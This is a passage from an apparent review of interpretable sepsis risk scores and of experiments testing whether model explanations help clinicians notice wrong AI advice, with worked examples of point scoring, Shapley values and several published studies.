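Each point now stands for 0.41. For a patient with all three items, the regression adds 2.54 to the sum, while six points add 2.46. The rounded score therefore understates the patient's odds of sepsis by about 8%, which would rarely change a decision.

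These weights happen to round well. If two other items had weights of 0.60 and 0.62, the first would get 1 point and the second 2, so the second would count twice as much despite having nearly the same weight. Dividing by 0.205 instead would be more exact, giving both items 3 points, but confusion would then be worth 6 points and every total would be harder to add up.

Sorting readings into bands can lose more than rounding does, but it can also help. A logistic regression with one weight for white cell count has to treat a rising count as always worse or always better. A table with separate points for low, normal and high counts can follow the U-shape that Ranzani and colleagues found.

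AutoScore, a program that Feng Xie and colleagues published in 2020, automates most of this work:

1. It ranks the candidate variables with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the patients.
2. It sorts each numerical variable into bands, usually at set percentiles.
3. It fits a logistic regression with a weight for each band, sets the lowest-risk band of each variable to zero, and converts the other weights to points by dividing and rounding.
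4. It builds a score from the top variable, then the top two, then the top three, and plots the AUROC of each on patients it has set aside.
5. The developer picks a number of variables from the plot, usually where the line levels off, and can move the cut-offs to familiar values such as a pulse of 110.
6. The developer tests the finished score on patients that none of the earlier steps used.

The plot shows how much performance a shorter score loses. If the AUROC is 0.79 with two variables, 0.82 with five and 0.83 with ten, the developers can see that going from five variables to ten adds only 0.01, and decide whether that is worth the nurses' time. A weakness is that the program adds variables in order of rank, even when they overlap. If the latest breathing rate and the highest breathing rate of the day both rank near the top, the score may include both before it includes a different kind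 of variable, such as age.

*Development and multicenter external validation of A Data-Driven Scoring System* (2025) used AutoScore to build a sepsis score for emergency departments. The Emergency Sepsis Risk Prediction (ESRP) score needs ten items that staff can collect when a patient arrives. The researchers built it from about 1.3 million visits in Minnesota and tested it in two other health systems:

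| Score | AUROC, Boston (448,804 visits) | AUROC, Stanford (118,385 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| ESRP | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| NEWS | 0.760 | 0.870 |
| qSOFA | 0.636 | 0.697 |

This is good evidence that a short score can work at other hospitals, since its AUROC was higher at both outside sites than in Minnesota (0.820). Its lead over NEWS was large in Boston but small at Stanford, so a hospital can't assume it would gain much by switching. False alarms would also be common. In Minnesota, the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.054. However, some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers identified sepsis by discharge codes, which in St. Louis missed most patients who met clinical criteria.

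### Searching for whole numbers directly

A developer who fits decimal weights and rounds them afterwards may not end up with the best whole numbers. RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, looks for whole-number weights from the start. It minimises:

(1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C × (number of features used)

For each patient i, sᵢ is the total score, including a fixed starting value, and yᵢ is +1 if the patient has sepsis and −1 if not. The first part, called logistic loss, is small when sᵢ has the same sign as yᵢ and large when sᵢ is far from zero with the opposite sign. A patient with sepsis and a total score of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, while one with a total score of −2 adds 2.13. The second part adds a fixed penalty, C, for each feature used. If C is 0.01, another feature has to reduce the average loss by more than 0.01 to be worth including. The weights must be whole numbers, typically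 from −5 to 5.

Epic's first model also had a penalty, but it applied to the total size of the weights. That penalty can leave dozens of features with small weights. RiskSLIM instead applies the same penalty to a weight of 1 as to a weight of 5, which favours shorter scores.

Finding the best score is difficult because 20 candidate features with 11 possible weights each give about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations. RiskSLIM repeatedly calculates a limit on how good the scores in a group of combinations could be, and discards groups that cannot contain the best one. If it finishes, it can prove that no better score exists under the rules it was given, but with many features it may take too long.

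FasterRisk, which Rudin and other colleagues published in 2022, is faster but does not provide the proof. It first looks for a small set of features with decimal weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping several promising sets at each stage. It then builds a pool of models by swapping individual features for alternatives that fit nearly as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by a range of numbers, much like choosing between 0.41 and 0.205 in the example above, and rounds the results so that the rounding errors partly cancel out. The developer can choose among the resulting scores and reject any that needs a slow blood test or gives a medically strange answer.

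Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared these methods on eight hospital prediction tasks, none of them specific to sepsis. The table includes AgentScore, their own method, and Optimal Checklists, an earlier method that picks one-point items from a fixed list:

| Method | Form of the model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Nested questions | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | Decimal weights | 0.72 |
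| AutoScore | Points for bands | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | One point per item | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Small whole numbers | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Small whole numbers | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | One point per item | 0.62 |

On average, AutoScore's points did as well as logistic regression, but the two differed widely on individual tasks. AutoScore was ahead by 0.06 on a task with kidney-injury patients and behind by 0.06 at predicting length of stay. On the kidney task it nearly matched the decision tree (0.84 against 0.85), which suggests that bands captured most of what the straight-line regression missed.

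RiskSLIM and FasterRisk did worse, at least with the settings used here. An exact search finds the best score only within the limits the developer sets, so tight limits on length and weights can reduce performance more than crude rounding does.

### Curves, merged trees and checklists

A generalized additive model keeps the structure of a sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds of sepsis = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

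The curve for temperature could be high at 35°C, low at 37°C and high again at 39°C. A nurse can't add up the curves by hand, but a screen can plot each one and mark where the patient falls on it. The plots also let a doctor spot a bad pattern and object to it before anyone uses the model. If a model has learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, as in Lipton's example, the plot for asthma shows the drop. Ranzani and colleagues used additive models in this way when they checked the SOFA-2 cut-offs against the data.

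An additive model loses interactions between features. Some versions restore a few of them by adding a chart for each chosen pair, but the model stays readable only while there are few charts.

Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build a point table from boosted trees, the method behind eCARTv5 and Epic's second model. They limit each tree to one yes-or-no test. If one tree adds 0.2 when the pulse is above 110 and a later tree adds 0.1 for the same test, the program can merge them into a single line worth 0.3. Hundreds of trees may shrink to a page this way. Deeper trees can't be merged into such a table because they contain interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another.

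Georgantas and Richiardi count each cut-off in the finished table as a rule. On four yes-or-no prediction tasks, their scores averaged 17 rules and AutoScore's averaged 41. A score with few variables can therefore still need a long table. Their tables also aren't ideal for mental arithmetic. In a heart failure example, smoking adds 1.1 points and a weak heartbeat adds 1.9. A systolic pressure below 120 adds 0.1, 120 to 129 adds nothing, and 130 to 139 adds 0.1 again. A developer would probably want to smooth out that small irregularity before showing the table to doctors.

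AgentScore produces the simplest format, a checklist with one point per item, and uses language models to find the items. One model sees summaries of the data, but no individual records, and proposes items such as a ratio of two measurements or a change over time. An ordinary program tests each proposal and rejects those that predict poorly or overlap too much with others. A second model removes items that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist, which the program tests again. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let a language model write the scores without these tests, the average AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

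Optimal Checklists also gives one point per item but scored 0.09 lower than AgentScore on average. The difference may come largely from the items, since AgentScore can create new ones. That would fit Robyn Dawes's 1979 finding, which Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite, that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones.

One-point items can also hide unequal weights. An AgentScore checklist for cystic fibrosis gives one point if a measure of lung function is at most 50% of the expected value and another if it is at most 30%. A patient at 28% gets both points, so very poor lung function in effect counts for two points, which is enough to classify the patient as high risk.

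Eighteen clinicians compared AgentScore checklists with FasterRisk scores and preferred to use the checklist in 81% of comparisons. The researchers told them to assume both were equally accurate, so the result reflects their preference for the format and doesn't show whether they would accept less accuracy to get it.

*Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (Lemaire, Mellouli and Jaquet, 2026) presents the most ambitious readable model, which is for sepsis. A program summarised hourly intensive-care readings as plain-language features and then selected 98 of them. The model reached an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.985 for boosted trees that used the same kind of summaries, though elsewhere the paper reports 0.971 for what appears to be the same model. All 3,940 patients came from one American hospital's database, had unusually complete records, and were about equally divided between sepsis and no sepsis,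 so accuracy on an ordinary ward could be far lower.

The most important feature is the lowest carbon dioxide level in exhaled breath during hours when blood calcium was above 8.075. Few doctors could say why calcium should matter or whether the value looks right for a patient, even though the description is easy to read. The researchers also show which changes would switch a patient's prediction from sepsis to no sepsis. In one case, the list includes lowering the patient's minimum temperature from 37.6°C to 31.3°C, which would be dangerous, and raising the typical share of oxygen in the inhaled air from 40% to 101%, which is impossible. Plain wording makes these problems easier to notice, but it doesn't make the model medically sensible.

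### A point score that isn't short

In *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) tested whether turning a sepsis model into points makes it less accurate, using data from 51,712 admissions to ordinary wards in Utah. Their score, STEWS (Sepsis Temporal Early Warning Score), draws on six vital signs, counting the two blood pressure figures separately. The software calculates the minimum, median, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each vital sign in six time windows, which gives 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 possible features, plus age and sex.

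The software drops features that don't differ between hours when sepsis is approaching and hours when it isn't, along with features that overlap too much with others. It divides the values of each remaining numerical feature into five bands, fits a logistic regression and converts the weights to points between −5 and 5.

The points-based score did as well as the regression. With both set to catch 90% of the hours shortly before sepsis, each had a positive predictive value of 0.051, and a statistical test confirmed that the two values were within 0.001 of each other. Kotter and colleagues conclude that making a score more interpretable doesn't necessarily make it less accurate.

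However, the regression had almost no accuracy to lose. The researchers had arranged the test data so that 5% of the hours came shortly before sepsis, which means that a score flagging hours at random would have a PPV of 0.050. The PPVs also imply how many of the other hours each score flagged by mistake:

| Score | PPV at 90% sensitivity | Other hours flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.050 | 90% |
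| STEWS | 0.051 | 88% |
| Logistic regression | 0.051 | 88% |
| NEWS | 0.053 | 85% |
| SIRS | 0.067 | 66% |

The margin for calling two scores equivalent was as wide as the gap between the regression and random guessing. The results also varied by more than this margin. In an earlier round with the same time windows, five versions of STEWS had an average PPV of 0.058. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of converting a good sepsis model into points.

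Both older scores, SIRS and NEWS, beat STEWS. SIRS has the advantage of including a white cell count. Kotter and colleagues also suggest that doctors who know SIRS and NEWS may order cultures and antibiotics because of those scores, and these orders would then count as sepsis in the data. A shortage of cases probably hurt STEWS more. Only 301 patients had sepsis, and about 210 of them were available to build each version. With 180 features in five bands each, there were up to 900 point values to estimate before the software removed any features.

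The design partly caused the shortage. STEWS needs 36 hours of readings, so the researchers excluded every patient who developed sepsis sooner, which was most of the patients with sepsis. After a reviewer pointed out delays in getting data, Kotter and colleagues added a warning that the score can't be used to monitor newly admitted patients.

STEWS wouldn't be easy to check either. A nurse might have to look up the points for the standard deviation of the diastolic pressure between 18 and 27 hours ago, and for dozens of other features. The researchers built a new version with its own features and points for each run of the experiment, so there is no single table to print. Whole-number points make each feature's contribution easy to read, but a method must also limit the number of features to keep a score short.

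### The argument from many near-equal models

Rudin thinks developers give up on simple models too early. Since 2019, Rudin has argued that hospitals, courts and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of complex ones that are explained afterwards. The argument is based partly on a claim about what kinds of models exist.

Take all the models whose loss is close to that of the best one:

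loss(model) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

Here ε is the largest difference the user considers unimportant. Researchers call this group the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The two breathing-rate regressions described earlier could both belong to such a set.

Rudin's argument starts from the noise in medical outcomes. Of two patients with identical readings, one may develop sepsis and the other may not. No model can tell them apart from those readings, so accuracy has a limit, and many different models can come close to it. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

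The last step is the weakest, because a large set doesn't necessarily include a score a nurse could add up. It may hold millions of variations on the same complicated model. The argument also depends on ε. A hospital that would accept a loss of 0.03 in AUROC has many more models to choose from than one that would accept only 0.005.

Small studies can also make models look more alike than they are. With about 300 sepsis cases, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.03, so a developer may find no significant difference between a simple score and a complex one only because the study had too few patients.

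A fair test needs a simple and a complex model with the same inputs and the same patients. eCARTv5's large lead over NEWS doesn't qualify, because eCARTv5 has many more inputs. A study of falls in three Johns Hopkins hospitals comes much closer. Nurses there already used a point score with 18 yes-or-no items. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, kept the items and recalculated their weights, with rules to keep the result sensible. No item could lower the risk, for example, and a higher age band could not count for less than a lower one. They also trained boosted trees on the same patients:

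| Model | AUROC with the 18 items | AUROC with 22 more features |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | 0.86 | – |
| Recalculated weights | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Boosted trees | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Better weights closed more than half of the gap between the original score and the trees, and adding 22 features improved both models by only 0.01. This supports Rudin's view that a simple model can often do much better than the one in use. But the trees still scored 0.03 higher, a difference too large to ignore in a study of about 34,000 hospital stays.

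Part of that lead may come from the trees being better at learning how nurses assign special precautions, rather than at predicting falls. Because falls are rare, and nurses try to prevent them in high-risk patients, the researchers labelled patients mainly by how many of these precautions they had received. Only 221 of the 13,945 patients labelled high-risk fell. When the researchers varied the number of precautions that counted as high risk, the simpler model's results were more stable. But its weights are decimals (0.6 of a point for being in one's sixties, for example), so staff would need software, or the weights would have to be rounded again.

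Georgantas and Richiardi also found that standard boosted trees beat their point scores on all four yes-or-no tasks, by 0.003 to 0.025 in AUROC. They tuned the trees more, so the true loss from using the simpler form may be smaller. On one task, predicting diabetes, plain logistic regression scored slightly higher than the trees.

In these examples, a simple model usually performs almost as well as the best complex one. Whether that is good enough depends on the ward. A difference of 0.02 might mean a few more false alarms a week in a small hospital and many more in a large one.

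There is less evidence for sepsis. The Dutch home-visit study compared points with exact values, but both of its models were simple, so it did not compare a short score with a complex model. A hospital with enough sepsis cases could do this on its own records by fitting boosted trees and a short score to the same inputs. If the trees were clearly more accurate, the developers could look for the reason, such as a trend or an interaction between lactate and breathing rate, and try adding it to the short score as one more line.

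## Explanations added to complex scores, and whether they help people catch errors

Many developers of complex sepsis scores add an explanation to the score, usually a list of the inputs that pushed it up or down. According to *BOBM*, a 2026 paper on a deep learning model for sepsis, such explanations help clinicians in "rapidly validating the medical rationale" behind a prediction. If so, clinicians who see explanations should reject more of a model's wrong predictions, but experiments have so far found little evidence that they do.

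### What the screens show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the Sepsis ImmunoScore's screen in its review of the product, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces. The model averages 1,000 decision trees and uses up to 22 inputs. In the sample screen, a patient scores 92 out of 100, with these readings:

| Raising the risk | Lowering the risk | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|
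| Breathing rate 63 | Platelets 423 | Albumin |
| Systolic pressure 77 mmHg | Creatinine 0.85 mg/dl | |
| Procalcitonin 5.47 ng/ml | Age 56 | |
| Sodium 150 mmol/l | White cell count 11.5 | |
| Temperature 39.9°C | | |
| C-reactive protein 217 mg/l | | |
| Chloride 117 mmol/l | | |

Each reading comes with the time it was taken. The platelet count is from 11:48 and the blood pressure from 22:47, so a clinician can see that the platelet count is 11 hours older. A breathing rate of 63 is also high enough to be worth counting again.

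Albumin is one of ten inputs that can be missing. When one is missing, the software estimates it from the patient's other readings, but the sample screen doesn't show the estimate.

The display lists whether each reading raised or lowered this patient's score, but not how the 1,000 trees combined the readings. Klemovitch (2024) therefore overstated what it shows in reporting that it explains how each reading "was used to calculate" the final score. The FDA (2024) named overreliance and misreading of the results among the product's risks in its authorisation order.

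TREWS and COMPOSER, the machine-learning systems described earlier, also list contributing inputs. Before TREWS, staff at one hospital used an alert that, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, went off when a patient met two SIRS criteria and one criterion for organ dysfunction. Staff could remember that rule, and the list in TREWS has to make up for its loss.

Clinicians can also miss the explanation. Epic's sepsis tool gives the percentage that each factor contributes to the score, but these figures are hard to find in the interface, and only one of the six clinicians interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) knew about them. Users in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* had a related problem, because they couldn't review the patient's record without leaving the alert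 window.

### How Shapley values share out a risk

The ImmunoScore's lists are based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The software version is usually called SHAP.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 5% risk of sepsis with no inputs known, 9% with only the breathing rate, 11% with only the lactate, and 25% with both. Together the two readings add 20 percentage points. As in the invented lactate tree earlier, the share that belongs to each reading depends on which one comes first:

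| Order | Breathing rate adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate first | 4 | 16 |
| Lactate first | 14 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 11 |

The Shapley method uses the average, so it credits 9 points to breathing rate and 11 to lactate. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* gives the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

credit for input i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

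Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs other than i, |S| is the size of that group, and v is the model's prediction when only the inputs in the brackets are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible input orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before input i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half. With 22 inputs, there are about 2.1 million groups for each input, so the ImmunoScore's software estimates the credits from 100 random rounds. It uses the same random numbers every time, so the estimates are repeatable, but they are still not exact.

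The software also needs a way to treat a reading as unknown, since a tree that splits on lactate needs a value. It commonly substitutes values from other patients and averages the results. If the substitution doesn't account for how readings are related, it can pair this patient's systolic pressure of 77 with someone else's diastolic pressure of 90. That combination is impossible because systolic pressure is always higher than diastolic, but the model's predictions for such combinations still affect the credits.

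Even exact credits hide the interaction. A model that simply adds its inputs can produce the same display:

| | Model with an interaction | Model that only adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 5% | 5% |
| Breathing rate only | 9% | 14% |
| Lactate only | 11% | 16% |
| Both | 25% | 25% |
| Credit shown for breathing rate | 9 points | 9 points |
| Credit shown for lactate | 11 points | 11 points |

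Suppose a nurse discovers that the breathing rate belongs to another patient and discards it. Subtracting the 9 points gives a risk of 16%, which is correct for the model that only adds, but the model with an interaction gives 11%. If the hospital's alert threshold were 15%, a nurse using the model with an interaction would wrongly expect the alert to remain.

The phrase "lowering the risk" is also easy to misread. The ImmunoScore's credits start from the average score of its training patients, all of whom had a blood culture ordered. A white cell count of 11.5, slightly above many laboratories' normal range, can therefore lower the score if the average patient in that group looked worse. According to the FDA's summary, an abnormal value may also get little credit because other inputs contributed more.

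A Shapley display therefore helps with some of the four kinds of checking more than others. Nobody can recompute the score from it. It partly shows what drove the result, but this depends on a convention for dividing credit among the inputs. It can help a clinician catch a wrong, old or missing input, but a plain list of readings and times would do this just as well. A complete list of inputs also helps clinicians judge what the score leaves out. If a screen shows only the top three, a clinician can't tell whether the model ignored age or age came fourth.

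### Objections to explaining a model afterwards

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a clinician can't tell which cases fall in the other 10%.

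Shapley values can be defended as summaries of a single prediction, which can leave out parts of the model without being false. This defence is strongest for scores that only add points, which least need explaining. For these scores, each Shapley value is the patient's points for an item minus the average across patients. If patients average 0.3 points for breathing on NEWS2, someone with 2 points gets a value of 1.7. The defence is weaker for tree models, because developers use them largely to capture interactions between variables, which Shapley values obscure.

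Lemaire and colleagues avoid the problem by building the explanation into their sepsis model. The model multiplies weighted probabilities, one for each of its 98 features, so each contribution on the list is part of the actual calculation. But a contribution can accurately reflect the calculation and still be medically puzzling, as in their calcium example.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised a different objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Even if an explanation is accurate, a person has to interpret it, and people tend to assume that the model used a feature for the reason they would have used it. In the BOBM paper, for example, the most important features were the lowest platelet count and the highest creatinine, and the paper treats this as a sign that the model is consistent with clinical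 knowledge. But both measurements are part of SOFA. If the researchers used SOFA to label patients as septic, a model could rank these features highly just because they help define the label.

Ghassemi and colleagues would prefer that hospitals rely on thorough validation. Validation is essential, but it can't replace checking individual results. If a list includes a breathing rate of 63, the nurse can at least verify that number.

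In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues argue that explanations produced after a prediction may not give the real reasons for it. Two nearly identical patients can also get different explanations. Babic and colleagues would rather focus on showing that a model is safe and effective, including through clinical trials.

Unstable explanations are a serious problem at the bedside, but less so for a hospital's data specialists, who can look at thousands of them together. If antibiotic orders had kept appearing near the top of the explanations for Epic's first sepsis model, someone might have noticed sooner that its scores reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. This is a good reason to calculate explanations, but it doesn't show that nurses benefit from seeing them.

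### When visible workings make a mistake harder to spot

In the best-known experiments on this subject, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) recruited 3,800 members of the public to estimate flat prices in New York with help from a model. In the main design, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. The predictions were the same for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

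People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

To test whether people could catch a large error, the researchers invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this flat at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the weights had the reason for the error in front of them, yet in three of the four experiments they corrected it less than people who couldn't:

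| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People first guessed the model's prediction | Corrected less |
| 2 | 750 | Same, with prices scaled down to typical US levels | Corrected less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Corrected less without the warning, no clear difference with it |

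Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. This fits the fourth experiment, where one sentence about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the effect. It also fits the third, where people priced the flat themselves first and so had a chance to notice what was strange about it. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's prediction and at estimating ordinary prices.

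The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and an experienced nurse knows far more about sick patients than most people know about New York property. The effect also depended on how odd the flat was. For a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, people moved away from the model's price by similar amounts whether or not they could see the weights. Still, the experiments show that people who can see how a model works don't necessarily notice when it goes wrong.

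### Clinicians who get wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions shown with the cases came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also got explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. With a biased model, the highlighted areas could be irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice the problem.

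| AI prediction | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions hurt much more than the standard ones helped. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost, an improvement that was not statistically significant. The true benefit could be as high as 7 points, but even then clinicians would have done better without AI.

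*Just Following AI Orders* found a similar effect in mental health emergencies. Clinicians and members of the public showed no bias when they decided on their own whether to send medical or police help. When they received instructions from a biased model, they chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-Americans.

Explaining good advice doesn't necessarily make it more useful either. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, but that further gain could easily be due to chance.

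Some studies report that explanations help, but a study can test whether they help people catch errors only if some of the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, including an explanation that made them less critical.

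### Doctors treating sepsis

In several experiments on sepsis treatment, intensive-care doctors had to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Because experts often disagree about the right dose, many of these studies can measure how much the AI influenced a doctor, but not whether the doctor was right to follow it.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 doctors 16 cases each. For each case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation listing its most important features. The AI recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with the explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with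 or without the explanation. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on a case either way, so few can have studied the explanation for long.

Some doctors commented that the features on the list made no physiological sense. How useful the doctors rated the explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they like a display will therefore learn little about how it affects their decisions.

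The same gap between opinions and decisions appeared in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians treated four patients each, three of them with AI advice. The researchers picked cases where the AI disagreed with usual practice. Adding a SHAP chart to the recommendation raised clinicians' ratings of its usefulness by 0.8 on a 7-point scale, and of its effect on their confidence by 1.1. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with or without the chart, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the recommendation.

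The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each, but the chart showed only why a patient belonged to a particular group, not why that treatment was recommended for the group. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood should favour fluids over a vasopressor, and rejected the recommendation. It was sensible to look for the reason in the chart, but the chart didn't show it. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, from least to most information, so growing familiarity with the AI may also have affected the ratings.

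The most realistic test took place in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to examine a mannequin, read its chart and choose doses before seeing the AI's advice. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which the researchers had written themselves. Every recommendation came with four kinds of explanation, including a list of important features and examples of similar past cases.

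The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion. A nurse, played by a researcher, then tried to talk some of them into changing their dose, and succeeded only 5% of the time. These results are much better than those from the X-ray study. But the unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had already made their own decision, which also helped people in the third flat-price experiment.

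The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Unsafe recommendations made up a third of the total here, but would presumably be much rarer in a usable product. If they made up 5%, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 32 of every 100 recommendations, and only 4 of those 32 would be unsafe.

Most of the doctors probably recognized unsafe advice by comparing the AI's dose with their own and seeing that it was far off, rather than by using the explanations. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, whose results also appear in Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the increase went to the recommendation. The average number of glances at each explanation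 rose from 75 to 94, which could be chance in such a small group. The doctors didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the study didn't test how the doctors would have done without them.

A larger experiment, published in October 2026, used advice that was wrong in less obvious ways. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care doctors six complex decisions with advice from this system. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had followed every recommendation,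 they would have done so only 31.8% of the time.

Doctors who got less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. This is some evidence against the view that a display should inform doctors without telling them what to do. The researchers think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted doctors to reconsider their assessment. If so, a clear statement that a doctor can disagree with may be a better safeguard than a page of supporting detail. However, doctors would have scored 31.8% by following the system's advice, so beating that figure doesn't show that they did better than they would have without any advice.

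### Displays that point to something to check

In the flat-price experiments, a warning about an unusual flat worked better than seeing the weights. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, found weak evidence of a similar pattern in sepsis. They watched 25 intensive-care doctors in training think aloud about complex cases, with displays of different kinds of information. One display listed the features that made a patient typical of similar patients and those that made the patient unusual. The typical features had no visible influence on anyone's reasoning.

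Unusual explanations did get doctors to check the record. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which can make extra fluid dangerous, although a recent scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this flag spent more time looking for other signs of heart trouble, then decided that the old problem had resolved and the patient could take more fluid. None of the six doctors who treated this patient without AI gave more than a litre. Nobody knows which group was right, and five doctors is a tiny sample.

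Other displays show what information is missing. While results are pending, the ImmunoScore screen lists the tests staff still need to order, such as lactate. If a required result hasn't arrived after three and a half hours, the software gives no score.

SepsisLab, the prototype in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration*, predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and draws a shaded band around the prediction to show its uncertainty. To calculate the uncertainty, the software fills in missing test results many times with plausible values and measures how much the predicted risk varies. It then ranks up to five tests by how much each is expected to reduce the uncertainty. A clinician can click on lactate, for example, and see its likely effect before ordering the test.

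A few well-chosen laboratory tests can greatly improve the prediction. The model behind SepsisLab had an AUROC of 0.79 with every laboratory result hidden, 0.89 when the software chose 9.6% of the results to reveal, and 0.90 with all of them.

Six clinicians tried SepsisLab on ten patients' records and liked it, though one warned about showing too much information at once. The researchers didn't measure whether it improved the clinicians' decisions. The uncertainty band around its risk score covers only the uncertainty from missing tests, so a model that has wrongly learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients can show a narrow band around a badly wrong score.

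Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, designed COMPOSER to label a case "indeterminate" instead of scoring it when the data look unlike anything in its training set, whether because of an error, missing readings or a new kind of patient. This could prevent some wrong alerts without any effort from the nurse, but it can't catch a wrong value that looks ordinary, such as a breathing rate of 23 that should have been 18.

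### Short scores also need people to look

None of these experiments used NEWS2 or another point score for sepsis, but the results suggest that a short score is not safe just because it is easy to check. A screen that shows seven readings with their points is much like the two-feature price model with visible weights. A nurse can predict the total and still not notice that one of the readings is wrong.

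Once somebody notices an error, the short score is easier to correct because the nurse can fix the total directly from the chart, whereas with a Shapley display the nurse would have to run the model again.

Hospitals could try the two changes that helped in the apartment-price experiments. Nurses could record how worried they are before they see the total score, much as people in the third experiment gave their own price first. The software could also mark readings that are unusual for the patient, such as a breathing rate of 23 after readings of 14 and 15 all morning. Neither change requires a complex model, and a hospital could test both by planting known errors in simulated charts and counting how many the nurses find.

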